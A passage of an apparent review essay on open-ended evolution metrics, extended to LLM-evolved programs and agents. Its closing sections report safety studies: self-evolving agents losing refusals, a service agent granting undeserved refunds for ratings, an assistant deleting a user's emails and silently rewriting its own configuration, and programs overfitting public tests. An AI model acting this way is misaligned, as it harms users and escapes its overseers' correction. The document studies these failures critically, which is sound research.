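Channon rejects both claims because Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow and Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley knew about the first problem but saw no reason why the curves would not cross, since new activity was rising in the model and falling in the shadow. Channon was unconvinced. On the existing data Channon is right, because under the 1998 method an activity below the shadow's counts as zero. It would take a longer run on a larger grid to find out whether the curves would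 have crossed.

Maley's conclusion does not depend on that dispute. Nobody would be satisfied with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system, so if it meets the definition, the definition must be missing something. Maley objected that the experimenter supplies the niches, whereas organisms in nature create niches for one another, and that the model's products never surprise anyone, because a parasite can only match its host more or less closely. Maley therefore wanted a test to also require growth in the complexity of the most complex organisms.

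The models also revealed an error in the other direction. When hosts and parasites evolve against each other, a successful parasite puts pressure on hosts to change, and the change makes the parasite's adaptation useless. Adaptations may then disappear faster than components that drift, and a measure based on age will miss them. Maley suggested counting the components that are young but already common:

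A_new(t) = number of components with pᵢ(t) > p₀ and aᵢ(t) < k₀,

where pᵢ(t) is the number of copies of component *i*, aᵢ(t) is its age, and a neutral shadow sets the thresholds p₀ and k₀. Suppose an adaptation spreads to 500 copies in three steps and a better one replaces it two steps later. With a minimum age of ten steps it would never count as adaptive, but it would count under Maley's rule if p₀ were 100 and k₀ were 10.

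### Attempts to break the classification

In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics for long-term evolutionary dynamics*, Stout and Spector (2005) deliberately tried to do what Maley had done with toy models. They felt that nobody had adequately tested whether the statistics exclude systems plainly unlike life. None of the systems they tried reached the unbounded class under the revised scheme, which subtracts component by component.

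Drift, fixed goals and changing goals all fail, for different reasons. Under drift, the real run and the shadow follow the same rules, so their differences cancel out on average. With a fixed goal, a population keeps its best adaptations but eventually stops finding better ones, so new activity ends. With a changing goal, the population keeps needing new adaptations but loses the old ones when they stop being useful, so activity cannot accumulate. Stout and Spector described this as a trade-off between innovation and persistence. As Channon quotes them, a system with both must always need something new while its old adaptations remain useful. They called this "a tall order" and doubted that any simple fitness function could achieve it.

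Stout and Spector's results are compatible with Maley's because the tests differed. Maley used the original shadow to set a threshold for new activity, did not subtract the shadow's activity component by component, and stopped every run while there was still empty space. Stout and Spector used the stricter correction and looked for lasting growth.

Urmodel 3 nevertheless points to a possible gap in Stout and Spector's experiments. Parasites at the edge of the occupied area keep meeting hosts with new patterns, so new adaptations are always useful there. Hosts in the middle never change, so old adaptations remain useful too. A very simple rule thus produces both innovation and persistence for as long as the grid has room. On a sufficiently large grid, the model might pass even the revised test, and enlarging the grid would raise the limit on diversity, as indefinite scalability requires. A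 run with a resetting shadow would show whether the model passes. Until then, the experiments are good evidence that drift and simple goals cannot produce a false pass, but weaker evidence about systems that keep expanding into new territory.

### Hintze's wandering agents

Arend Hintze's 2019 paper *Open-endedness for the sake of open-endedness* similarly challenges measures of complexity and diversity. Taylor (2020) describes the model in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Agents start at the centre of a grid and follow a genome of right, left and forward instructions. They earn points for every square they cross, but the more agents cross a square, the fewer points each gets, so an agent does best by going where others do not.

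Hintze measured a genome's complexity by its compressed file size, and diversity by the number of single-instruction edits needed to turn a genome from one run into a genome from another. Both grew exponentially. Hintze argued that the model met all the requirements several earlier papers proposed for open-ended evolution, although the agents' most impressive behavior was wandering around. Hintze considers better definitions of complexity and diversity more important than whether a system can run forever.

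The choice of measures explains much of this result. Both can rise simply because genomes get longer. A random list of moves hardly compresses below about 1.6 bits per move, so doubling its length roughly doubles its compressed size. Two long random lists also need more edits to match than two short ones. The program that lists every string in order, which Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used as a trivial example of open-endedness, benefits from the same weakness. Hintze's result concerns complexity and diversity, not evolutionary activity, so it does not contradict Stout and Spector's.

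Taylor disputes that the model meets all the requirements and rejects the conclusion that open-endedness is not worth studying for its own sake. Tierra also produced complex and varied programs at first, and researchers took up open-endedness because Tierra then stopped innovating. Building a system that reaches an impressive level of complexity is a different goal from building one that keeps innovating.

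Taylor also argues that Hintze's model can explore a fixed space of possible paths but cannot find anything that opens up a new space. "Forward" always means one step forward, because the model's world has no physics through which a combination of instructions could acquire a new effect. In a simulated physical world, a genome might describe a body part whose possible uses depend on its surroundings. This limitation explains why the model seems trivial better than its lack of complexity does. But Taylor found it by examining the model's design, and a rising curve of complexity or diversity would not have revealed it.

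### Components that nobody has named

Geb and the toy models raise doubts about systems that pass, but a test could also miss a real innovation. Researchers must decide what the components are before they can calculate activity, so the statistics will not directly register a new kind of component. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this in 1998 and called it the "emergence" problem. It does not arise for fossils, because palaeontologists sort them into families afterwards. They thought researchers usually understood the artificial systems of the time well enough to choose components confidently.

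They also replied that an important innovation often leaves traces at lower levels. When multicellular life arose, for example, someone counting only cell types would still have seen a burst of new activity, because bodies contain many specialised types. Echo showed no such burst, which they took as a sign that it was probably not producing higher-level innovations.

The example supports the reply only in part, because the trace depends on what the observer had chosen to count.

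| Component | What appears when cells begin to live in groups | Likely trace in new activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | some new genes, alongside old ones with new uses | may be weak |
| Cell type | nothing at first, then specialised cells | strong but delayed |
| Multicellular body | the first body | direct, but only if already on the list |

Cell types are the most favourable choice among the lower levels, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Genes would probably give a weaker signal, because choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, already have some of the genes that animals use to hold their cells together. If evolution mainly puts existing genes to new uses, a count of new genes will show little when the change happens.

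The cell-type signal would also appear late. The simplest multicellular groups consist of similar cells that stay together after dividing, so they may add no new type. Specialised cells come later, and they must persist for some time before they count as adaptive. The cause of the burst would also be unclear, since a sudden increase in single-celled species could produce the same curve. The reply therefore works best for an innovation that has already had large consequences. The absence of a signal at the lower level, as in Echo, is weak evidence that nothing new has formed above it.

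A system's class can depend on the level at which its components are counted, so a researcher who tries several levels and reports the one that passes has made the test easier to pass.

De Pinho and Sinapayen mention that participants at the York workshop discussed a way to avoid naming components in advance. Researchers could model the world at the level of physics and chemistry, so that genes, cells and bodies would all have to form from the same basic parts. But a body would appear in the data only as a pattern among a vast number of particles, and an observer or a program would still have to recognise it before anyone could count it.

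## Applying the measures to AI that evolves programs and agents

AI systems that evolve programs usually log every program, its score and its parent, so their records are far more complete than any fossil catalogue. However, a literature search in December 2026 found no study that computes evolutionary activity statistics or MODES scores for a population of language-model agents. Several recent studies use parts of these methods, such as a condition without selection or a record of descent, and their results suggest how researchers would have to adapt the rest.

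The closest use of activity statistics is in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*. The components it tracks are the rules that patches of simulated matter carry with them, so no language model takes part in the evolution. The paper compares several ways of deciding which rules survive when streams of matter merge. Activity was highest when the outcome depended on both how much matter carried each set of rules and how well those rules suited their surroundings. When the simulation averaged the incoming rules instead, activity was close to zero, because nearly every point on the grid acquired its own blend and no blend spread.

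A language model that rewrites a program nearly always produces a new text. If every distinct text counts as a component, the population will contain many components that never spread, and the statistics will show little activity however much the programs improve.

### Components, births and lineages

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose records are detailed enough for a full translation of the measures. Organon runs the usual loop of selection, rewriting and scoring, with a language-model worker for each attempt. It favours high-scoring parents, and at first its active population keeps the highest-scoring programs up to its capacity. It also records every attempt, including failures.

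| Term | Equivalent in Organon |
|---|---|
| Component | a program, or a method that several programs share |
| Birth | an attempt that adds a program to the active population |
| Death | removal from the active population |
| Generation | as many births as the population has places |
| Lineage | the recorded links from parent to child |
| Persistence filter | count a program only if it has living descendants a set number of births later |
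| Neutral shadow | a parallel run with random parents and random removals |

A shared method is usually the better component. To define it, Bhushan and colleagues have a language-model judge reduce each machine-learning solution to a signature that lists the type of model, the training objective, the features used and similar choices. The judge ignores comments, logging and random seeds, and treats two solutions with the same signature as duplicates. However, a signature covers only the choices on its list. Behaviour is an alternative where it is easy to record. For evolved equations and heuristics, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) measures novelty by comparing outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so differently written programs with the same outputs count as the same.

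Researchers also need to treat death carefully in systems that never remove anything from their archive, because a component's age there shows only when it was added. They could instead count how often the system picks a program as a parent, much as they count citations for patents.

The small size of these populations is a problem for the persistence filter. Suppose Organon's population holds 20 programs and replaces one at a time. If selection were random, it would take nearly 400 births on average before all 20 descended from a single earlier program. (This is half the figure for populations that replace a whole generation at once.) Many runs are much shorter. In the main run of *The View from Nowhere* (2026), self-modifying coding agents produced two children in each of ten generations, 20 in all. Their scores ranged from 34 to 45 out of 60 test tasks. If each task had been an independent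 trial with a 70 per cent chance of success, luck alone would typically have moved a score by three or four tasks, so selection between such agents would be partly random.

Descent is also harder to trace than in Avida. An Organon worker receives findings from earlier attempts along with the parent program, so a technique can pass between lineages through these findings, and the transfer would not appear in the family tree. A persistence filter could then discard a program as a dead end even though its best idea had spread throughout the population.

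### A shadow with a language model in it

Organon can easily be set to choose parents and removals at random, but scores also influence the run in less obvious ways. A worker may see scores in the material it reads before writing new code, and it may test and reject several drafts before submitting one. Organon can also rewrite its own selection rules after studying its results. A strict shadow would have to hide the scores from the workers and copy each rule change from the real run at the same moment. The researcher must also decide whether programs that fail to run may survive in the shadow, since removing them is a form of selection.

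A shadow needs about as many language model calls as the run itself. But it could skip the scoring, which often takes a lot of computation, because nothing in the shadow depends on scores.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. In two markets, agents that ran out of money disappeared, and a language model created each replacement by rewriting a successful agent's prompt. One market fined wrong answers, and the other charged for tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. A third condition was close to a neutral shadow: two random agents disappeared each round, and their replacements came from random parents. The table gives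 averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 2 | 6.7 |

Accuracy appeared to rise even without selection. With only ten runs this could be chance, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the language model tends to write prompts that lead to longer and more accurate answers. Random copying errors in Avida have no such bias. If the effect is real, then by comparing the last round with the first we would attribute 57 points of improvement in the market with fines to selection, but the comparison with the third condition supports only 27. A shadow therefore has to use the same language model, with the same instructions, as the real run.

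The lineage counts show why the births should match as well. Coalescence theory predicts that about six founding lineages would survive two random replacements per round, close to the 6.7 observed. With only 0.74 replacements per round, about ten should survive by chance, but the market with fines retained only 5.1, so comparing 5.1 with 6.7 understates the effect of selection. Bedau and colleagues' shadow for Echo avoids this error because it copies the timing of every birth and death.

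Language models may also keep returning to earlier program structures when nothing selects among their edits. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs controlled an agent on a grid. They reduced each program to a skeleton that kept its loops and conditions but not its particular actions or directions. In 87 per cent of these chains of mutations, more than 93 per cent of mutations led to a skeleton that had already appeared. A conventional operator, which replaces part of a program with random code, showed no comparable convergence.

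This affects the activity threshold because a component that disappears and returns resumes its old count. A skeleton that the model often generates could therefore build up a high count in the shadow without selection. The threshold would then rise, and the statistics might miss real adaptations. If the shadow used random mutation instead, the threshold would be too low, and skeletons that the model often generates would look like adaptations.

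### What coding agents evolve

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of evolving programs so far. It collected 121 runs from four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, that use language models to edit code. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Five language models wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The dataset contains 10,672 programs, with their scores, parents and the exact prompts that produced them.

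The researchers read a sample of the edits and sorted them into nine types. A language model then labelled the rest.

| Type of edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | only numbers or settings |
| Local refinement | details within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | a core part of the algorithm gives way to a different approach |
| Composition | a new part joins the existing ones |
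| Efficiency | the same result takes less computation |
| Bug fix | an error disappears |
| Pruning | a part disappears |
| Refactor | the code has a new layout but behaves the same |
| External dependency | the program starts or stops using an outside library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but edits involving an outside library were the most likely to raise the score. Their odds of doing so were 3.6 times as high as for other edits, while the ratio was about 1.6 for both efficiency and architectural changes. The library figure is based on only 104 edits, and the library label was the only one on which the model and a human checker agreed poorly. The model and the checker chose exactly the same set of labels for 74.5 per cent of 200 edits.

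An edit that is likely to raise the score may contribute little to the final result. Edits involving efficiency, outside libraries or hyperparameter tuning were all overrepresented among those that set a new record. Tuning was also common in the search as a whole.

To find out how much tuning could achieve alone, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and froze their structure. A standard optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values for the numbers in the code. The tuning gap is

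Δ = (best score of the evolutionary run) − (best score from tuning one program).

A large positive gap would mean the run had found something tuning could not. In one run on a geometry problem, evolution reached 0.521 in 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886, a gap of −0.365. Tuning matched or beat the run's final score for 13 of the 15 programs compared. Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs the researchers tried to tune.

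This is good evidence that simple tuning could have produced much of the late progress in mathematical runs. It does not show that structure was unimportant, because the programs already contained whatever structure the run had evolved by then. Pelleriti and colleagues give no single figure for the share of gains due to new structure, and it cannot be calculated from the labels because two-thirds of edits have more than one. An edit that replaces an algorithm often changes several numbers too, and it is impossible to tell from the score which change helped.

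The replay tests checked whether record-setting edits were lucky accidents. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 such edits and gave a language model the original prompt ten times for each. The new programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original record-setting program. Their median score was 76 per cent of the original's. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible, but this percentage is hard to interpret without the program's score before the edit. If the original edit had raised the score from 90 to 100, a replay that scored 76 would have made the program worse.

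The runs also reintroduced deleted code. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines added to a program had already appeared in its lineage and been removed, usually about five rounds earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one case, the same cooling rate, 0.99992, was repeatedly removed and added back. The main text describes these lines as exact repeats, but an appendix also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats may be lower. In MODES terms, a returning line adds to change but not to novelty. Counting new lines per round without excluding those that had been deleted earlier would therefore overstate how inventive a run was.

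The scores could be misleading. For the programming contests, the researchers compared scores on the public tests that guided evolution with scores on hidden tests that did not. In nine of 30 cases, the hidden score fell while the public one rose. An activity statistic would still correctly count the responsible code as adaptive, because it persisted through selection. But the statistic measures adaptation to the evaluator, which may not reward what the operator wanted.

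### Agents that leave texts for one another

Unlike the programs in these runs, which all work towards a score, the agents in *TerraLingua* have no assigned task beyond what their prompts suggest. Each run starts with 20 language-model agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food, exchange energy and messages, and reproduce. An agent lives for at most 100 time steps, but the texts it writes can outlast it, and later agents can read, edit or destroy them. Offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with random changes. The system thus has two kinds of component: traits that pass from parent to child, and texts that influence later texts.

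The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. They used language models to rate each text's novelty and trace which earlier texts had influenced it. They measured complexity by combining vocabulary, sentence structure, compressibility and how well a language model could predict the text. The table compares four of the versions.

| Version | Average length in steps | Highly novel texts | Complexity |
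|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 0.21% | 0.68 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 0.19% | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 1.06% | 0.63 |
| Agents cannot see existing texts | 2,251 | 0.12% | 0.60 |

Most texts had a novelty score of zero. Of the eight versions, the one with plentiful food and longer memory produced the largest share of highly novel texts, but its longest chain of influence between texts averaged 102 links, compared with 175 in the standard world. The researchers concluded that agents in the standard world built on earlier work more systematically, and that novelty without lasting lineages is not enough for open-endedness.

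The general point is sound, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the runs differed in length. Worlds in the standard version lasted four times as long, which gave chains more time to grow. Per time step, the chains in the world with plentiful food grew more than twice as fast. Run length also affects novelty, because in a long run each new text has more earlier ones to differ from. The problem with the creative version is that it produced too few texts. Its agents wrote fewer than ten each and hardly ever reproduced, so a typical run produced about 200 texts, and 0.19 per cent of 200 is less than one text.

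The version in which agents could not see existing texts is a useful control. It removes inheritance between texts, whereas a neutral shadow removes selection. Any chain of influence the tracing model still finds must have passed through messages or memory, or be an error. The researchers found only shallow chains in this version, which supports their tracing method.

### Picbreeder without people

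In the systems above, a language model writes the new material. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used models to select it instead. The study rebuilt Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures between 2008 and about 2016. A small neural network draws each picture, and random mutation changes the network. Users chose the pictures they liked as parents, published the results, and continued from one another's work. The replication replaced these users with vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text. Each run consisted of 2,000 sessions of 20 generations.

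The researchers compared the resulting archives with the human one, using four measures:

- Semantic recall is how closely the archive's best matches resemble 1,824 named objects.
- Visual coverage is how widely the pictures spread out in a model's space of image embeddings.
- Semantic coverage is the same measure applied to captions that a model writes for the pictures.
- Tree balance is how evenly descendants are distributed across the branches of the family tree.

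They also ran a version in which every choice was random, which serves as a neutral shadow.

| Who chose the pictures | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model with default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
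| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With default settings, the model's choices produced more recognisable pictures than random choices did, but not more varied ones. The archives contained dozens of near-copies of a few designs, and the low tree balance shows that the model kept returning to the same ancestors. Human choices increased visual coverage by 0.069 over the random baseline, compared with 0.002 for the model. Without that baseline, the model would seem to perform nearly as well as humans, because its coverage score of 0.614 is 90 per cent of theirs.

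Earle and colleagues also gave the model up to 1,000 personalities, one drawn at random for each session. This brought visual coverage close to the human level and semantic coverage slightly above it. But in the archives made with many personalities, unlike the others, 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures were uninterpretable patterns, which apparently received widely varying captions. Subtracting the random baseline does not correct for this, because the model selected the patterns. The same model also wrote the captions, so selection and measurement probably missed the same faults. Checking a sample of the highest-scoring pictures by eye revealed the problem, which was not visible in the coverage scores.

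Random choice scored highest on tree balance, so a higher value is not necessarily better. Tree balance can indicate whether the search depends on a few ancestors, but only when read alongside the other measures.

### Recall or invention

A language model is trained on a vast amount of human work, so when one of its programs uses a technique for the first time in a run, the model may be reproducing it from its training data. One edit in the coding-agent dataset switched a program to JAX and Optax, two public libraries, and the score rose sharply. The technique was new to the run and useful there, but people had already invented it. In TerraLingua, the text "Hello, I'm alive!" received the maximum novelty score of 5 because it was the first text in its world.

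Evolutionary activity statistics were not designed for systems in which a language model writes the mutations. In Tierra or Geb, mutation is random, so a complicated component that works must have evolved during the run. A language model can write such a component from what it already knows. Comparing the run with a neutral shadow, in which selection is random, shows whether selection was needed, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge, because the same model writes the edits in both. In Picbreeder, the model only selects, so replacing its choices with random ones removes its knowledge altogether.

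When a model writes the code, independent sampling is the other necessary control. The researcher gives the model the original task many times, without any earlier programs or scores, and checks which components appear. Together with the random selection control, this lets the researcher distinguish three possible sources of a component found in the real run.

| Appears in independent samples | Appears with random selection | Likely source |
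|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | the model can supply it directly |
| no | yes | repeated editing |
| no | no | selection during the run |

The independent-sampling control must use as many attempts as the evolutionary run. If the model produces a certain technique once in 1,000 attempts on average, a run of 10,000 programs will almost certainly contain it, but a control of 1,000 samples has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Even a control of equal size will miss some rare techniques, so it helps to repeat the control and see how much the two sets of samples differ.

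Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, show how much this control can change a result. Their system evolves language models by merging existing ones, while another model invents tasks for them. They scored each group of models by the share of test questions that at least one member answered correctly. Groups of eight evolved models beat a single larger model by 10.2 per cent on average, but the larger model had only one attempt at each question. The advantage was only 2.0 per cent when the comparison was with eight attempts by one ordinary model the same size as each evolved model. Most of this came from one of the four model families, and the other three gained less than half a per cent on average. A group of models can therefore appear to have acquired new skills when it has mainly had more attempts.

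Neither control can prove that a component is new to the world. A model may have learned a technique in training but use it only when its prompt contains a particular error message or half-finished program. The technique would then be absent from the independent samples and look like a product of the run. Researchers could rerun the prompt with parts of its context removed to test what triggered the technique, and search published code for earlier uses.

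The source of novelty also affects how long it is likely to last. If a run's new components come mostly from what its model learned in training, they should become rarer as that material is used up, as in the Heaps' law example of a fixed list of words. Switching to a model with more knowledge could then restart growth that had levelled off, even if nothing else changed.

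## Whether novelty is a sign of danger

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that operators should treat it as a warning when a run keeps producing novelty. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, in which an observer who stops learning today will always find some later artefact harder to predict. A safety check made today relies on what that observer knows, so it may not cover what the run produces later.

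### When a safety check stops applying

Let h(A) be the harm that an artefact A does, and M_t what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk of an artefact at a later time s is

R_t(A_s) = E[h(A_s) | M_t],

and the artefact counts as acceptably safe if this is no higher than a limit ε. Certification fails if

for some t < s < u, R_t(A_s) ≤ ε but R_t(A_u) > ε.

In words, the observer judges one future artefact safe, but the risk of a still later one exceeds the limit.

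Both estimates use today's knowledge. As written, the condition therefore describes an operator who can already see that the later artefact is too risky. The argument needs an operator who cannot see this, which would be

R_t(A_u) ≤ ε but R_u(A_u) > ε.

For example, an operator with a risk limit of 0.1 might estimate the thousandth program's risk at 0.05 today and at 0.3 once the program exists.

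Novelty does not guarantee that either condition will ever hold. It makes the artefact hard to predict, but a safety check only has to predict the harm. Picbreeder could only produce pictures, so people could judge its potential for harm without foreseeing which pictures its users would breed a year later. A program with access to a customer database, however, can do damage through actions nobody foresaw. In both cases novelty weakens the evidence, because tests of earlier programs reveal less about a later one that has little in common with them.

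Sheth and colleagues accept part of this. They give a parallel condition for alignment, which uses a score for how far an artefact departs from human values, and write that this condition is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". Their condition for harm isn't either, because it needs the function h. Learnability also suggests a remedy, because an observer predicts a given future artefact better after seeing more earlier ones. The formal argument therefore supports repeating safety checks during a run, but gives little reason to expect that a novel run will become dangerous.

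Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents involving OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent. In the first, the agent's working memory filled up, and the software that compressed it discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting its user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. Deleting email is a familiar action for an assistant, so a measure of new behaviour would probably have missed it. In the second, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. Comparing each night's file with the previous one would have revealed the change.

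### Three levels of incentive

Harm can arise from the gaps between objectives and incentives that Ecoffet and colleagues described. The table's example is a customer-service agent that learns from its ratings.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | what the designer wants, including the absence of harm | satisfied customers at a reasonable cost |
| Explicit incentives | what the search rewards | high ratings |
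| Agent incentives | what the agent comes to pursue | giving refunds |

A gap between the last two levels may stay hidden until the surroundings change. Hunger helped human ancestors survive by making them eat, but the same drive contributes to obesity where food is plentiful. An agent can likewise become harmful without changing, and no measure of the agent's novelty would detect that.

Open-ended search makes such gaps harder to close because the designer shapes the products indirectly, by setting the incentives and the environment for a long chain of interactions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer's role to that of an economic regulator or an organisation that allocates research funds. They leave open whether such a search has regularities that designers could use to steer it.

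They also don't regard every gap as a failure. Much of what people value, including justice and intellectual life, comes from pursuing ends other than reproduction. A designer might want agents to develop goals beyond those the search rewards, so a detector for such departures would also flag welcome ones.

### Four combinations of novelty and harm

Documented cases exist for every combination of novelty and harm.

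| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| High novelty | "killer bees", the result of an attempt to increase honey production | agents that developed their own topics and mixed languages |
| Low novelty | a service agent that learned to give undeserved refunds | Tierra after it stalled and produced only neutral variants |

The killer bee example comes from Ecoffet and colleagues, who also mention the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest. The toads did great ecological damage and did not solve the pest problem. They were new to Australia but already known in the Americas, so their novelty, too, depends on the observer. A comparable case among evolving AI agents is harder to document, because the studies of harm described below did not measure novelty.

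*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes ten harmless agents that ran on the same language model and chose their own conversation partners for 30 rounds. Pairs that often talked to each other moved away from the group's average topic, as measured by embeddings, while other pairs moved closer to it. In a repeat with another model, some agents wrote sentences that mixed English and Chinese. The shift in topics was small, about 0.002 per round, so novelty was high only in the sense that it kept growing. Foxes are a clearer example of harmless novelty, since breeders made them tame in 30 generations.

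These cases show that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, but it could still make harm more likely. Suppose a run produces 1,000 programs, of which 100 are highly novel, ten are harmful, and four are both. A highly novel program is then six times as likely to be harmful as any other (4 per cent against 0.67 per cent). But an operator who inspected only the highly novel programs would examine 96 harmless ones and miss six of the ten harmful ones. Researchers would have to measure these proportions in real runs to know how useful novelty is as a sign of harm.

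### Four routes to unsafe behaviour

The refund case comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025). They define misevolution as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. They tested four parts of an agent that can change.

| Route | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the agent retrains itself on tasks it generates | versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and UI-TARS | safety fell in every model trained on its own data |
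| Memory: the agent stores lessons from past tasks | Qwen3-Coder-480B | refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools: the agent writes tools and reuses them | eight, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average |
| Workflow: the agent rearranges its steps | Qwen2.5-72B | refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The tool result has no earlier value for comparison, so it measures how often new tools lead to unsafe behaviour, not whether safety declined. In each of 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for it. It then received a similar job with a possible trap, such as an archive whose contents could overwrite system files. About half the failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

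Repeated attempts may explain the workflow result. Optimisation replaced a single attempt at each task with three separate attempts and a step that combined them, and nothing in this new workflow looked dangerous. If each attempt had a 36.3 per cent chance of refusal and the system refused only when all three did, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests. That is close to the observed 5.6 per cent, although real attempts at the same request would not be fully independent. Shao and colleagues also found that the last step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful one.

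Safety declined gradually in models that retrained themselves for 200 steps, but abruptly in the service agent. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer requests and tested the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the high rating for the refund is a plausible cause.

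In a broader test, researchers gave seven models past experiences from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. No model behaved unsafely without these memories, but the average unsafe rate with them was 71.8 per cent. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the experiences by hand, so the test shows that memory can cause such behaviour but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

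### Which measures would have moved

Shao and colleagues did not compute any of the measures of activity, complexity or novelty, so the table is an analysis of what those measures would probably have registered.

| Change | Measure most likely to move | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | number of new tasks solved | responses to harmful requests |
| Refund habit | activity of the refund rule, counted by use | whether customers deserved the money |
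| New tool | number of new tools | the missing security check |
| New workflow | number of steps that affect performance | which answers the last step prefers |

The refund habit would not have raised a count of new action types, because the agent could already issue refunds, and an archive of past actions would have contained close matches. But a counter like those Bedau and Packard attached to their bugs' rules would have risen quickly once the agent began to offer refunds often. Non-neutral activity would also have jumped, because the share of replies that offered a refund rose. Both statistics would correctly have recorded a successful adaptation, since the explicit incentive was a high rating.

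Prediction error would have depended on what the observer was predicting. Someone predicting how much money the agent paid out would have been surprised at round 60, but someone predicting only its ratings might have noticed nothing.

### Results from 2026

According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), "adaptation itself becomes a source of safety change" in such agents. Later experiments support this, and in several of them the harmful behaviour consisted of familiar actions.

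*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes seven models that collected experience only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often on all three benchmarks. The researchers read cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved ordinary steps, such as opening something and placing an object inside, so a count of new actions would hardly have changed.

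Zhao and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the effect. On one browser benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of harmful requests before gaining experience and 51 per cent afterwards. When extra instructions of the same length replaced the experience, it carried out 38 per cent. The content of the experience therefore mattered, but measuring only prompt length would not have distinguished the experience from the extra instructions.

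*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is even harder to reconcile with novelty as a warning. Agents in the study received skills, which are written procedures for tasks, and then harmful requests. They took unsafe actions in 53.4 per cent of cases with skills that matched the request, 43.4 per cent with random skills and 39.1 per cent with unrelated text. The most relevant guidance was the most dangerous, and it probably had the smallest embedding distance from the task.

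Zhang and colleagues also let skills evolve for 100 steps, using feedback only from harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, while unsafe actions on harmful requests rose by 4.9 points. A measure of adaptation would probably have risen too, but it would also have risen if the skills had improved without loss of safety.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. The evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the static ones failed none. These results exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tests that the static agent passed and the evolving one failed. Across all the test versions tried during the search, evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and static agents failed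 833 (24 per cent). This comparison still favours the static agents somewhat, because the researchers kept revising tests towards the contrast they wanted.

In one case, an evolved tool removed private details only on request, though it should have removed them by default. An embedding distance could miss such a small change, as with the file-sorting program that began to delete backups.

Das and colleagues also labelled 480 written reasoning traces from one model. Most general labels, such as planning and checking, barely changed after evolution. The distance between evolved and static agents was 0.023 for general labels but 0.057 for safety labels. For example, the share of traces that kept an unsupported claim rose from 43.3 to 69.6 per cent. The two distances are only roughly comparable because they use different sets of labels, but a novelty score based on general reasoning would probably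 have given a weaker signal than one based on how the agent handled risks.

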